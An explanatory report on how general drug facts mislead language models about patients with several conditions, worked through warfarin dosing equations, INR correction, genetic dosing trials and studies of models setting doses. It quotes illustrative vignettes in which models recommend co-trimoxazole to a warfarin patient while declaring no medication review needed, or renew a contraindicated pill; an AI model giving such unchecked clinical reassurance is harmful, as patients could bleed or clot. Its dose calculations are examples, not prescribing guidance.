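# Why general drug facts can mislead a language model about patients with several conditions: the example of warfarin dosing

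## How a true statement about a drug can be wrong for a patient

Prescribers look medicines up in drug references, which list what a drug treats, how much of it to give and when to avoid it. Nearly everything in them is a statement about a population, such as that metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. Such a statement, called a reference fact in this report, can be true and well supported and still lead to the wrong prescription for a patient whose kidneys are failing, for example, or who already takes a medicine that interacts badly with the new one. Large language models, which generate text after training on very large amounts of it, have given this old problem a new form, because a model can reproduce a reference fact word for word when the patient needs something else.

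The patients most exposed to this problem have a comorbidity, a condition alongside the one being treated. More than half of people aged 65 and over in the UK have two or more long-term conditions, according to *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions* (Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues, 2026). A patient's conditions, medicines, test results, age and circumstances make up the patient context of a prescribing decision.

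### What drug references contain

The label is the official reference for a drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it after analysing the manufacturer's application. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) describes the label's audience as health care practitioners, because the law requires a licensed practitioner to supervise the use of prescription drugs. The FDA relies on these trained readers to consider the patient's circumstances when they use the label.

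*21 CFR § 201.57* (2017), a US federal regulation, requires a drug's label to list its indications, which are the recognised diseases or conditions that the drug treats, prevents or diagnoses. The label must also list contraindications, which are situations where the risk of using the drug clearly outweighs any possible benefit, perhaps because of the patient's age, another illness or another medicine. It must include dose changes for groups such as children, older people and patients with kidney or liver disease. Labels therefore contain a good deal about patients who differ from the average, but these facts are in separate sections, and the highlights, a summary at the top, leave many of them out. The highlights must state that they "do not include all the information needed" for safe use.

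A drug's list of contraindications can include only known hazards, so it will omit a dangerous combination that nobody has studied. Some warnings are also too vague to act on. In *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), the FDA asks manufacturers to replace phrases like "use with caution" with a specific step, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring.

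Compendia condense this material for quick use. The *British National Formulary* (BNF), the one most UK clinicians consult, draws on manufacturers' product information, the medical literature and expert opinion. References can disagree about the same drug. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) noted in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* that one manufacturer's information for the antidepressant amitriptyline listed any past heart attack as a contraindication, while the BNF listed only the immediate recovery period after one.

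Clinical guidelines start from a disease and recommend treatments for it. In England, the main publisher is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Encyclopedia entries are shorter and usually cover a drug's main uses, how it works and its common side effects, for readers who don't prescribe it.

### Why the evidence describes populations

Much of the information about benefit in these references comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison and measure the average difference in outcome between the groups. Researchers can't tell from that average which individuals benefited, and it applies most directly to people like those who took part.

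People in drug trials are a selected group. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* (He, Morales and Guthrie, 2020) covers 50 studies that applied the entry criteria of 305 trials to ordinary patients with the same disease. The median trial would have excluded 77.1% of them. The median was 83.0% for trials in high blood pressure, 81.7% in type 2 diabetes and 96.0% in asthma, but only 34.9% in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Comorbidity was among the most common reasons for exclusion, used by 117 of the 174 trials for which the studies clearly reported the criteria they applied. The comparisons at low risk of bias gave a lower average exclusion rate of 59.9%.

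Trial results can still apply to patients with comorbidities. Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*, reanalysed individual data on 128,331 participants in 120 trials and found no evidence that comorbidity changed how well the drugs worked. A statement such as "this drug lowers blood sugar" therefore probably holds for someone with one or two extra conditions. However, few participants had more than three comorbidities, the trials were not designed to answer this question, and the analysis dealt mainly with benefit. Prescribing also depends on the right dose, the risk of harm and how much the benefit matters to the patient, all of which can change even when the drug still works.

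### Four ways the bare statement misleads

A drug rule has the form "if condition C holds, do A". A is an action, such as starting a drug, lowering its dose or stopping it. C is the applicability condition, the fact about the patient that must be true before the rule applies. People usually quote A alone, and this can mislead in four ways:

- The statement is an average over patients who differ. Tight control of blood sugar is a common aim in diabetes, but the diabetes guideline reviewed by Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, allowed looser control in older people, for whom evidence in favour of tight control was absent.
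- The statement omits C. Metformin suits most people with type 2 diabetes, provided that their kidneys work well enough.
- Another illness or medicine reverses it. Pioglitazone lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, but heart failure is a contraindication to it.
- The patient's situation changes which decision is at issue. Statins prevent heart attacks over years; for a patient with months to live, the question is whether to stop them.

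The metformin case shows how exact C can be. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. In the guidance that Dumbreck and colleagues used, a prescriber should review the dose when eGFR falls below 45 mL/min/1.73 m² and avoid the drug below 30. The FDA (2016) ordered changes to the kidney guidance on metformin's US labels, including a recommendation to obtain the patient's eGFR before starting the drug. Applying the rule "metformin for type 2 diabetes" therefore requires the patient's eGFR, which comes from a blood test and cannot be in the reference.

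Kutner and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and benefit of discontinuing statin therapy*, randomly assigned palliative care patients to continue or stop taking statins. According to the review *Deprescribing in Palliative Cancer Care*, the 381 patients had an expected survival of between one month and one year, time to death did not differ significantly between the groups, and those who stopped rated their quality of life higher. The patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. These results are compatible with the evidence that statins prevent heart attacks, but they concern whether patients near the end of life should stop taking them, which the indication does not address.

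Omitted conditions and reversals overlap, since one could always add "and no heart failure" to the rule for pioglitazone and treat the reversal as an omitted condition. In practice they need different remedies, because a missing kidney threshold is usually somewhere in the drug's own label, while a reversal may appear only in a document about the patient's other disease or medicine, which a person reading about the first drug has no reason to open.

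### Single-disease guidelines and patients with several diseases

Medical researchers described this problem in detail well before anyone asked a language model about drugs. Boyd and colleagues reviewed guidelines for nine common chronic diseases. Seven discussed older adults or comorbid diseases, but only four addressed older people with multiple comorbidities. The researchers then applied every relevant guideline at once to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways), all of moderate severity. Where the guidelines allowed a choice, the researchers picked the cheaper and simpler option.

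She would have taken 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five different times, for $406 a month, along with 14 recommended activities such as diet and exercise. Each recommendation was defensible for its own disease, but some of the treatments worked against each other. The anti-inflammatory drug for her osteoarthritis can raise blood pressure and weaken the diuretic meant to lower it. Combined with the aspirin for her diabetes, it also makes bleeding more likely. The exercise advice could conflict too, because the osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise and the diabetes guideline cautioned against it for some patients with advanced nerve damage in the feet.

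One invented patient cannot show how common such conflicts are, and Dumbreck and colleagues argued that hand-picked cases like this probably overstate the problem. They instead counted conflicts, starting from the NICE guidelines for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure. Three clinicians used the BNF to check each recommended drug against 11 other common conditions and against the drugs that NICE recommended for those conditions. They counted a drug–disease interaction if patients with the other disease should generally avoid the drug or, for kidney disease only, change its dose. They counted a potentially serious drug–drug interaction if the BNF advised prescribers to avoid the combination or to use it only with caution and monitoring.

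| NICE guideline | Drugs or classes recommended | Drug–disease interactions | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Potentially serious drug–drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 23 | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Depression | 13 | 6 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 10 | 10 | 111 |

The guidelines included very few of these interactions. The diabetes guideline included one of its drug–disease interactions and two of its 133 drug–drug interactions, and the heart failure guideline included none of its 111.

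The counts are of possible pairs, though, and "potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. A statin for diabetes can interact dangerously with ciclosporin for rheumatoid arthritis, but only 1.4% of people with type 2 diabetes have rheumatoid arthritis, and few of those will take ciclosporin. Patients take a common antidepressant with the painkiller tramadol much more often, because over 27% of people with depression also have a painful condition. Dumbreck and colleagues concluded that no paper guideline could list every interaction. Kidney disease accounts for 43 of the 48 drug–disease interactions, so if a prescriber checked one extra fact about each patient, kidney disease would be the best choice.

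In another worked case, several rules apply to the same patient. A 72-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes already has heart failure, atrial fibrillation and an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 37. His heart failure rules out pioglitazone. A sulphonylurea, another standard diabetes drug, interacts with the warfarin he takes. Warfarin is an anticoagulant whose dose depends on so many facts about the patient that it illustrates the whole problem especially well. Metformin remains possible with close monitoring, and he chooses it. If his eGFR had been 30, metformin would have been close to being ruled out as well.

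Guidelines have improved only partly in the twenty years since the example of the invented 79-year-old. Pretorius and colleagues reviewed 56 NICE guidelines issued between 2013 and 2024. All but one gave some advice on coexisting conditions, but only 11 referred explicitly to multiple long-term conditions and none had a section on them. The guidelines covered 30% of the possible pairings between their disease and a condition in the same organ system, and 7% of the pairings with a condition in a different organ system. Many of the uncovered pairings may need no advice, but the conflicts in both cases above involved different organ systems.

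### How a language model answers, and where the patient drops out

A language model working from memory relies on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. It writes an answer one token at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token and selecting one. Drug facts exist in the weights only as patterns that make some continuations more likely than others. The model will therefore probably produce a general statement that occurs in thousands of documents more readily than an exception that occurs in a few.

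A model can fail to account for a patient's kidney disease in two ways. The user may never mention the disease and the model may answer without asking, or the disease may be in the input but the model does not connect it with the rule. Qu and Färber (2025), in *MediEval*, give the example of a model that correctly names severe kidney impairment as a contraindication to metformin, but fails to apply this when the impairment appears in a long, untidy patient record. They suggest that training may teach models to recall facts in isolation, which is plausible but hard to verify from the outside.

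Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents to answer from. A basic system works in four steps, and patient context can go missing at each:

1. Query. The system turns the user's question into a search. If the query names only the drug and the disease, the patient's other conditions have no influence on what comes back.
2. Search. Software ranks stored passages by how closely they match the query. A passage on dosing in kidney disease may rank too low to be included.
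3. Passages. The system puts the best matches into the model's input. A paragraph on the usual dose can arrive without the contraindications, which a label keeps under another heading.
4. Answer. The model writes a reply from the passages, often with citations. It may drop a qualifying clause, or keep the clause and never compare it with the patient.

RAG makes it easier to trace a statement to a sound source, but the statement may still not apply to the patient. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can mislead even when every line is accurate, because the system takes facts out of context and follows the wording of the question too literally.

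Developers measure progress with benchmarks. A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Many medical questions involve no patient. Others describe one in a paragraph, for which the question's writer has already picked the relevant facts out of the record. Qu and Färber find a similar split in existing tests. Those built on medical knowledge leave out real patients, while those built on health records often check whether a model can extract information but not whether its conclusion is medically sound.

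Accuracy also depends on which patients the questions describe. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about one drug rule, and C, the condition the rule depends on, holds in 90 of them. A model that always gives the rule's answer, A, without checking C scores 90%, and its ten errors are all on patients for whom the rule is wrong. A model that checks C every time but makes ten unrelated mistakes gets the same score.

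## A warfarin dose worked out for a patient with several conditions

Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors prescribe it to treat and prevent clots in the veins and lungs, and to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation or an artificial heart valve. They can tell from a blood test within days or weeks whether a warfarin dose was right, which is not true of most prescribing decisions. Researchers can therefore measure how far the dose given by a general rule was from the dose a particular patient turned out to need.

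### How warfarin works and who takes it

The liver needs vitamin K to make four blood-clotting proteins, factors II, VII, IX and X. This process inactivates the vitamin, and an enzyme called VKORC1 reactivates it. Warfarin blocks VKORC1, so the liver has less active vitamin K and makes fewer working clotting factors. A second liver enzyme, CYP2C9, breaks down the stronger of warfarin's two chemical forms, as Cullell, Carrera and colleagues (2018) explain in *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. Medicines that slow CYP2C9 therefore strengthen warfarin's effect, and medicines that speed up the enzyme weaken it.

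Doctors track warfarin's effect with the international normalized ratio (INR). A laboratory measures how long a sample of the patient's blood takes to clot, divides this by the normal time, and raises the result to a power that corrects for the sensitivity of the test chemicals. A healthy person who takes no anticoagulant has an INR of about 1, and the usual target on warfarin is 2 to 3. The drug protects poorly against clots when the INR is below 2, and the risk of bleeding rises when it is above 3 or 4. According to figures cited by Cullell and colleagues, warfarin and similar drugs prevented 15 deaths and 15 non-fatal strokes among 1,000 patients with atrial fibrillation, and caused 8 major non-fatal bleeds outside the skull.

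The maintenance dose, the steady dose that keeps a patient's INR in the target range, varies widely between patients. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) analysed 4,798 patients from several countries. Their mean dose was 32.3 mg a week, with a standard deviation of 17.4 mg, so many people need less than half the average dose or more than one and a half times it.

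The direct oral anticoagulants (dabigatran, rivaroxaban, apixaban and edoxaban) are newer alternatives to warfarin that work quickly, have simpler dosing and need no routine INR tests. However, Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) list mechanical heart valves as a contraindication in their supplement to the *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guidelines for Pharmacogenetics-guided Warfarin dosing*. The drawbacks they list include cost and dependence on the kidneys, which remove between 25% and 80% of the drug. The people who still take warfarin include those with mechanical valves, those who cannot afford the newer drugs and some with poor kidney function.

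### The label and the shorter rule that people quote

Under the label for Bryant Ranch Prepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2023), one of the generic versions sold in the United States, prescribers must individualise the dose according to each patient's INR. If they don't know the patient's genotype, the usual starting dose is 2 to 5 mg a day, and typical maintenance doses are 2 to 10 mg. The factors that should influence the starting dose include age, weight, sex, race, other medicines, comorbidities and variants of the VKORC1 and CYP2C9 genes. The label also contains more specific statements:

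- Patients aged 60 or over tend to have a higher INR than expected, so prescribers should consider lower doses for elderly people. Only 2.4% of the participants in controlled warfarin trials with available data were 75 or older.
- Liver disease can strengthen the drug, and these patients need closer monitoring for bleeding. The label gives no figure for a lower dose.
- Kidney disease requires no change in dose but does require more frequent INR tests. It is also a risk factor for bleeding.
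- For patients with known gene variants, a table gives expected maintenance doses, from 0.5–2 mg a day for the most sensitive group to 5–7 mg for the least.
- Pregnancy is a contraindication, except in women with mechanical heart valves who are at high risk of clots.

Everyday practice reduces all of this to one number, 5 mg a day. Bragg's *Practical tips for warfarin dosing and monitoring*, a review based on practice at the Cleveland Clinic's anticoagulation clinic, advises starting most patients on that dose. This is reasonable as a general rule. Roughly half of patients who take a fixed 5 mg a day have an INR between 2 and 3, according to NEJM Clinician. But 5 mg is at the top of the label's usual starting range, and people can easily drop the word "usually" when they repeat the rule.

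The misleading statement about warfarin is thus often a shortened version of the label, which is clear that doses differ. The kidney passage is just as easy to shorten badly. "No dosage adjustment is necessary" is an accurate quotation, but the next sentence advises more frequent testing, and a retrieval system that returned only the first sentence would omit that advice.

### A worked example

Dosing equations are an attempt to put patient context into the rule. The best-known pair comes from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, a group of research teams that pooled their patients' data. For *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), the consortium used 4,043 patients to build one equation from clinical facts alone and another that adds genotype, then tested both on a further 1,009 patients. Sharabiani, Bress and colleagues (2019),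 in *A Computer-Aided System for Determining the Application Range*, give the coefficients of the clinical equation:

√(weekly dose in mg) = 4.0376 − 0.2546A + 0.0118H + 0.0134W − 0.5695M + 1.2799E

A is the patient's age in decades, H the height in centimetres and W the weight in kilograms. M is 1 if the patient takes amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that slows CYP2C9, and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the patient takes carbamazepine, phenytoin or rifampicin, enzyme inducers that speed up the breakdown of warfarin, and 0 otherwise. The formula also includes terms for race: −0.6752 for Asian patients, +0.4060 for Black patients and +0.0443 where race is mixed or missing. Squaring the total gives the weekly dose.

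The table applies the equation to two invented white patients. Age is entered in completed decades, 5 for the man and 7 for the woman. The table illustrates how the equation works and is not dosing advice.

| Term | Man of 52, 185 cm, 80 kg | Woman of 78, 155 cm, 60 kg | Same woman on amiodarone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.0376 | 4.0376 | 4.0376 |
| Age | −1.2730 | −1.7822 | −1.7822 |
| Height | +2.1830 | +1.8290 | +1.8290 |
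| Weight | +1.0720 | +0.8040 | +0.8040 |
| Amiodarone | 0 | 0 | −0.5695 |
| Total | 6.0196 | 4.8884 | 4.3189 |
| Weekly dose (total squared) | 36.2 mg | 23.9 mg | 18.7 mg |
| Average daily dose | 5.2 mg | 3.4 mg | 2.7 mg |
| A fixed 5 mg a day (35 mg a week) would be | 3% lower | 46% higher | 88% higher |

The fixed dose almost exactly matches the dose the equation predicts for the man. It is nearly one and a half times the woman's predicted dose, and nearly double once she takes amiodarone. Amiodarone lowers her dose by 22%. *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose of warfarin* (2008) reports the same effect, from an equation a different team fitted to 1,015 patients. If she took carbamazepine instead, with nothing else changed, the consortium's equation would give 38.0 mg a week, twice her dose on amiodarone.

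The race terms are less reliable than the others because they are population averages, which the equation is meant to avoid relying on. The clinical equation subtracts 0.6752 for Asian patients, while the consortium's genetic equation, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, subtracts only 0.1092. Race was probably a proxy for VKORC1 variants that lower the required dose and are common in Asian populations. For an Asian patient without those variants, the clinical equation will tend to give too low a dose.

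### Heart failure, liver disease and an antibiotic

Suppose the woman on amiodarone also has heart failure and liver disease, and her doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (co-trimoxazole), a common antibiotic combination, for a urinary infection. The equation has no term for heart failure, liver disease or the antibiotic, so it still gives 18.7 mg a week. All three tend to raise her INR, so she probably needs a lower dose.

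Liver disease has the clearest mechanism. According to the Bryant Ranch Prepack label, a damaged liver makes fewer clotting factors and breaks down less warfarin, so the same tablet has a larger effect on blood that already clots slowly. Her INR may be above normal before she takes any warfarin. The 2022 *Warfarin Management Adult Ambulatory Consensus Care Guidelines* from UW Health, an American hospital system, list a raised INR before treatment (for example, above 1.4) as a sign that a patient will usually need less of the drug.

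Heart failure probably acts through the liver too. When the heart pumps weakly, blood backs up into the liver and impairs it, with the same two consequences. The label gives heart failure as a reason to prescribe warfarin, because it raises the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation, but doesn't list it among the conditions that increase the INR response. Someone who searched the label for "heart failure" would therefore find support for prescribing the drug but no warning about the dose. An unsigned clinical page, Mediscuss' *Warfarin Dosage Adjustment*, does include congestive heart failure among the conditions that raise the risk of bleeding on warfarin, but gives no mechanism.

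The antibiotic slows CYP2C9, so warfarin builds up. It may also kill gut bacteria that produce some of the body's vitamin K, and a patient who eats little while ill will get less of the vitamin from food. The label lists co-trimoxazole in a table of CYP2C9 inhibitors, but includes a general statement two sections later that studies of antibiotics and antifungals have not shown consistent effects on warfarin levels in the blood. On its own, that statement could reassure a reader about one of the antibiotics most likely to cause trouble, although advice to monitor the INR closely comes directly after it.

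Johnson and colleagues warn that dosing equations cover only some of the important interactions. The label gives 14 examples of drugs that inhibit CYP2C9, and the consortium's equation includes one of them, amiodarone. The main reason is probably that researchers can estimate a drug's effect only if enough of their patients take it. Of the 4,798 patients Liu and colleagues analysed, 220 took amiodarone and 51 took an enzyme inducer. Patients with this woman's exact combination would be far rarer. The equation also predicts a stable dose, whereas a week of antibiotics changes the dose she needs only temporarily.

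The UW Health guidelines advise a lower starting or maintenance dose if a patient has several factors that increase sensitivity to warfarin, but they leave the size of the reduction to the clinician's judgement.

### How INR tests correct the dose

Prescribers can measure a patient's response to warfarin and adjust the dose, so the first dose doesn't need to be perfect. The label's schedule is daily INR tests after the first dose until the results settle in the target range, then tests every one to four weeks. If the woman started on 5 mg a day, her INR would probably climb past 3, and her doctor would lower the dose and test again.

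The correction takes time because warfarin does nothing to clotting factors already in the blood. Factor VII falls by half within 4 to 6 hours, but factor II takes about 60 hours. The INR can therefore begin to rise before the patient is well protected against clots, because much of the factor II remains. For the same reason, doctors who treat a new clot continue heparin, a fast-acting anticoagulant, for the first four or five days of warfarin. The full effect of a dose can take three or four days to appear, so a doctor who increased the dose after each low reading would overshoot.

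How much to change the dose also depends on the patient. Thrombosis Canada (2021) recommends basing the response to an out-of-range INR on the size of the deviation, the patient's history of similar readings, and any strong risk factors for clots or bleeding. Some dosing equations include the patient's response to warfarin. One by Lenzini and colleagues, reproduced by Johnson and colleagues, predicts the maintenance dose from the INR after several days of treatment, the doses already taken, genotype, and clinical facts including diabetes and past stroke. If everything else is equal, an INR twice as high lowers the predicted dose by 30%. The INR reflects the combined effects of the patient's liver, heart, diet and medicines, including effects that the equation has no term for.

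A doctor can use the tests to correct a dose only if someone orders them in time. A seven-day antibiotic course can begin and end between routine tests four weeks apart, so the label calls for extra tests whenever a patient starts or stops another medicine. If the doctor has reduced the warfarin to allow for the antibiotic, the reduced dose will soon be too low after the antibiotic course ends.

### How close the predictions come

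Researchers usually count a predicted dose as accurate if it falls within 20% of the stable dose that the patient eventually needed. A fixed 35 mg a week meets this standard only for patients who need between 29.2 and 43.75 mg. It fails for the 46.2% of the consortium's patients who needed 21 mg or less or 49 mg or more. By a rough estimate from the mean and spread in Liu and colleagues' data, the fixed dose would be accurate for a little under 30% of patients, assuming the square roots of the doses follow a bell curve.

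The clinical equation improves on this, but mainly for people who need a low dose. According to *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data*, it identified 33.3% of the patients who needed 21 mg or less and only 7.2% of those who needed 49 mg or more. The genetic equation identified 49.4% and 24.8% of these groups. Using a stricter margin of 15%, Sharabiani and colleagues found the clinical equation accurate for 985 of 4,237 patients (23%).

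Genotype greatly affects the predicted dose. The next table shows the doses that the consortium's genetic equation predicts for the same 78-year-old woman if she were not taking amiodarone, alongside the ranges in the label.

| The woman's gene variants | Label's expected dose, mg a day | Genetic equation, mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| None that lower the dose | 5–7 | 5.0 |
| One low-dose copy of VKORC1 | 5–7 | 3.6 |
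| Two low-dose copies of VKORC1 | 3–4 | 2.5 |
| Two low-dose copies of VKORC1 and one slow copy of CYP2C9 (variant 3) | 0.5–2 | 1.5 |

Her predicted dose more than triples from the bottom row to the top. In the middle two rows, it is well below the label's range. Each range on the label comes from patients with the same genes but different ages and sizes, and this woman is older and smaller than most of them. The genetic equation from *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose of warfarin* gives almost the same doses for the first three rows (4.9, 3.6 and 2.6 mg), so the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of formula.

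The genetic equations still miss the actual dose by more than 20% for most patients. When Liu and colleagues fitted a genetic equation of the same type to the consortium's data, its predictions were within 20% for 44% of patients, and the best of the more flexible machine-learning methods reached 46%. The equation was this accurate for 63% of patients who needed intermediate doses, 33% of those who needed high doses and 17% of those who needed low ones. Regression would be expected to produce this pattern because it estimates the average dose among people who share the listed characteristics. If a patient needs an unusually high or low dose for some unlisted reason, the estimate will be too close to the middle. The equation still describes a population, though a much narrower one than "5 mg a day" does.

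Sharabiani and colleagues trained a classifier to flag in advance the patients for whom the clinical equation would be wrong by more than 15%. The average error among the patients it did not flag was 8.9 mg a week, compared with 10.7 mg for the whole test group. But its reported sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 27% mean that it flagged about three quarters of the patients whose predictions were poor and 73% of those whose predictions were good, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. The information used to calculate the dose seems to be of little help in judging whether the dose is reliable.

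*Prospective validation of the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium algorithm in high-risk elderly people*, by Filippelli, Signoriello and Manzo, reports the most relevant evidence on comorbidity, the VIALE study. The study followed 376 patients aged 65 or over who were starting warfarin, had at least one other condition and regularly took at least two other drugs. Most began on 35 mg a week. Among the 283 who reached a stable dose, the median was 20.3 mg a week, or 2.9 mg a day. The genetic equation predicted a median of 23.8 mg a week, came within 20% of the stable dose for 37.5% of patients, and explained 31% of the variation in dose. It did worst in patients who took warfarin for atrial fibrillation rather than after valve surgery, coming within 20% for 27.6% of them.

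These results fit the argument that unlisted illnesses lower the needed dose below the prediction. They don't prove it, because the study had no comparison group of healthy older people and cautious doctors may have kept some doses low. Filippelli and colleagues point out that most earlier tests of the equation either excluded patients with comorbidities or did not report them. The usual figures may therefore overstate the equation's accuracy for the patients who most need an individual dose. Cullell and colleagues estimate that, across patients in general, known genetic and clinical factors together explain about half of the variation in dose.

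### Two trials of genetic dosing

A better dose prediction is useful only if it improves treatment, which two randomised trials tested in 2013. Both measured time in therapeutic range, the share of time that a patient's INR stays within its target, but they reached opposite results.

The COAG trial (Clarification of Optimal Anticoagulation through Genetics) assigned 1,015 patients to a dose from either a clinical equation or one that also included genotype. The assigned equation set the dose for the first five days, and neither patients nor clinicians knew the dose for the first four weeks. Over those four weeks, the two groups spent about the same share of time in range, 45.2% with genotype and 45.4% without.

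The EU-PACT trial (European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy), published as *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin*, compared genotype-guided dosing with standard dosing in 455 patients with atrial fibrillation or venous clots. In the genotype-guided group, a rapid test identified each patient's genotype before treatment, and equations set the dose for the first five days. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 67.4% of the time in the therapeutic INR range, compared with 60.3% for the standard group. Fewer patients in the genotype-guided group had an INR of 4 or more.

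The different comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. EU-PACT's equations used age, height, weight and amiodarone as well as genes, while its control patients began on a standard regimen, so its 7-point gain could have come partly from the clinical facts. COAG used those facts in both groups and tested only what genotype added. Together, the trials support using patient data instead of one dose for everyone, but they give little reason to think a genetic test adds much once a prescriber has used the clinical facts. INR testing probably narrowed the gap between groups in both trials, since after a week or so the results reflect the effect of the patient's genes anyway. Neither trial was large enough to show whether better INR control led to fewer bleeds or clots.

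COAG also found that Black patients spent less time in range with genetic dosing (35.2%) than with clinical dosing (43.5%). About a quarter of COAG's patients were Black, while almost all of EU-PACT's were white. Genetic dosing probably did worse in Black patients because COAG's equation covered VKORC1 and only the two CYP2C9 variants best known from white patients. Several other CYP2C9 variants that lower the dose a patient needs occur mostly in people of African ancestry. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the commonly tested genes explain about 35% of dose variation in white patients and 10% in African Americans. The equation would have treated a Black patient with one of the untested variants as having normal CYP2C9 and set the dose too high.

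## Language models asked to set or check a dose

A dosing equation uses a fixed list of inputs, whereas a language model can read a whole clinical note. The model's training text also covers far more interactions than any equation does. The model could therefore account for illnesses and medicines that the equations leave out, if it connects each one to the dosing decision.

### A bladder infection in a patient on warfarin

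Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review errors involving AI one case at a time, as surgeons review deaths and complications. In one of their five worked cases, a 72-year-old takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation, with a latest INR of 2.3. The patient has pain when urinating, no fever and a urine test that suggests infection, and the doctor wants to start an antibiotic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recommended co-trimoxazole twice a day for five days and added, "No additional medication review required."

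This case is an illustration, not a report of something that happened in a clinic. Its form lists the source as "clinician report", but the paper calls all five cases illustrative, and its appendix shows that the answers came from short vignettes run under one fixed set of instructions. The paper lists only potential harm.

The answer relied on a correct general fact, that co-trimoxazole is a standard treatment for a simple bladder infection. But it was a poor choice for a patient on warfarin, because it strengthens warfarin's effect and makes bleeding more likely. Mui and colleagues wanted the model to point out the interaction, suggest another antibiotic such as nitrofurantoin or fosfomycin "when appropriate", and prompt the doctor to monitor the INR. Nitrofurantoin is safer with warfarin but works poorly in people with reduced kidney function. The vignette includes no kidney test, so a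 good answer would also have asked for one. The model's instructions were to name any missing information that would change its recommendation.

The prompt mentioned the warfarin in its first few words, and a model of this generation could almost certainly have described the interaction if the doctor had asked about it directly. The failure therefore resembles Qu and Färber's example of a model that has learned the rule about metformin and kidney disease but does not apply it to a specific patient.

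Two of the other cases follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended amoxicillin "at standard dosing" for a 17 kg child with an ear infection, without working out the 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day that the child's weight called for. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro renewed a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen for a woman who had once had a clot in her leg, which is a contraindication. The paper gives no error rate, because it doesn't report how many vignettes the researchers tried or how often the same prompt produced a safe answer. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had co-written the paper, and their agreement was only about how to label the failures.

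### GPT-4 compared with cardiologists

A larger test, *Retrospective modeling study of ChatGPT (GPT 4) warfarin dose adjustment in patients* (Tezcan, 2026), used the records of 180 patients at a cardiology clinic in Konya, Turkey, whose INR was outside the range of 2 to 3. GPT-4 proposed a new weekly dose for each patient from the clinical data that the doctors had used, including the INR, the reason for taking warfarin, comorbidities and the current dose. Its proposal was within 1 mg of the doctor's dose for 74% of patients and within 2 mg for 84%. The average dose was 27.5 mg a week for GPT-4 and 28.0 mg for the doctors.

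These are close matches, since 2 mg is about 7% of the average weekly dose. But GPT-4 was given the current dose, and doctors usually change warfarin by a modest percentage at a time, so any method that made a small change in the right direction would often have come close to the doctor's dose. The doctors' doses are also an imperfect standard, because 28% of the patients did not reach the target range on them.

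No patient took a dose that GPT-4 chose. Tezcan used standard assumptions about how the INR responds to a change in dose to estimate that 69% of patients would have reached the target range on GPT-4's doses, compared with the 72% who did on their doctors' doses. Such assumptions normally describe an average patient. If liver disease made someone unusually sensitive to warfarin and GPT-4 failed to allow for it, the calculation could still predict an INR in the target range. The study therefore cannot detect the error that matters most for patients with comorbidities. Its low rates of major bleeding (1.1%) and clots (0.6%) are not evidence about GPT-4's doses either, because the patients were taking their doctors' doses. The study describes its findings as a source of hypotheses and calls for supervised trials.

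GPT-4 also had an easier task than a model reading a full record, because someone had already picked out the facts a cardiologist would consider. But in the antibiotic vignette, the question was about an infection, and the model had to identify the warfarin as relevant without help.

### General questions about warfarin

Models score very well on questions that don't involve a particular patient. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) put 40 common patient questions to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four cardiovascular surgeons rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, scientific adequacy and clarity, without knowing which model had written each one. ChatGPT averaged 4.46 overall and Gemini 4.48. Harmful or clearly incorrect advice was rare. Common reasons for lower marks included oversimplified answers and missing warnings, such as the need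 for individual INR monitoring.

Many of the questions, such as whether to take warfarin with food, have the same answer for nearly everybody. The answers to others depend on a fact the question leaves out. One patient asks whether an INR above 3 is a cause for concern, but the target range extends to 3.5 for some people with mechanical heart valves.

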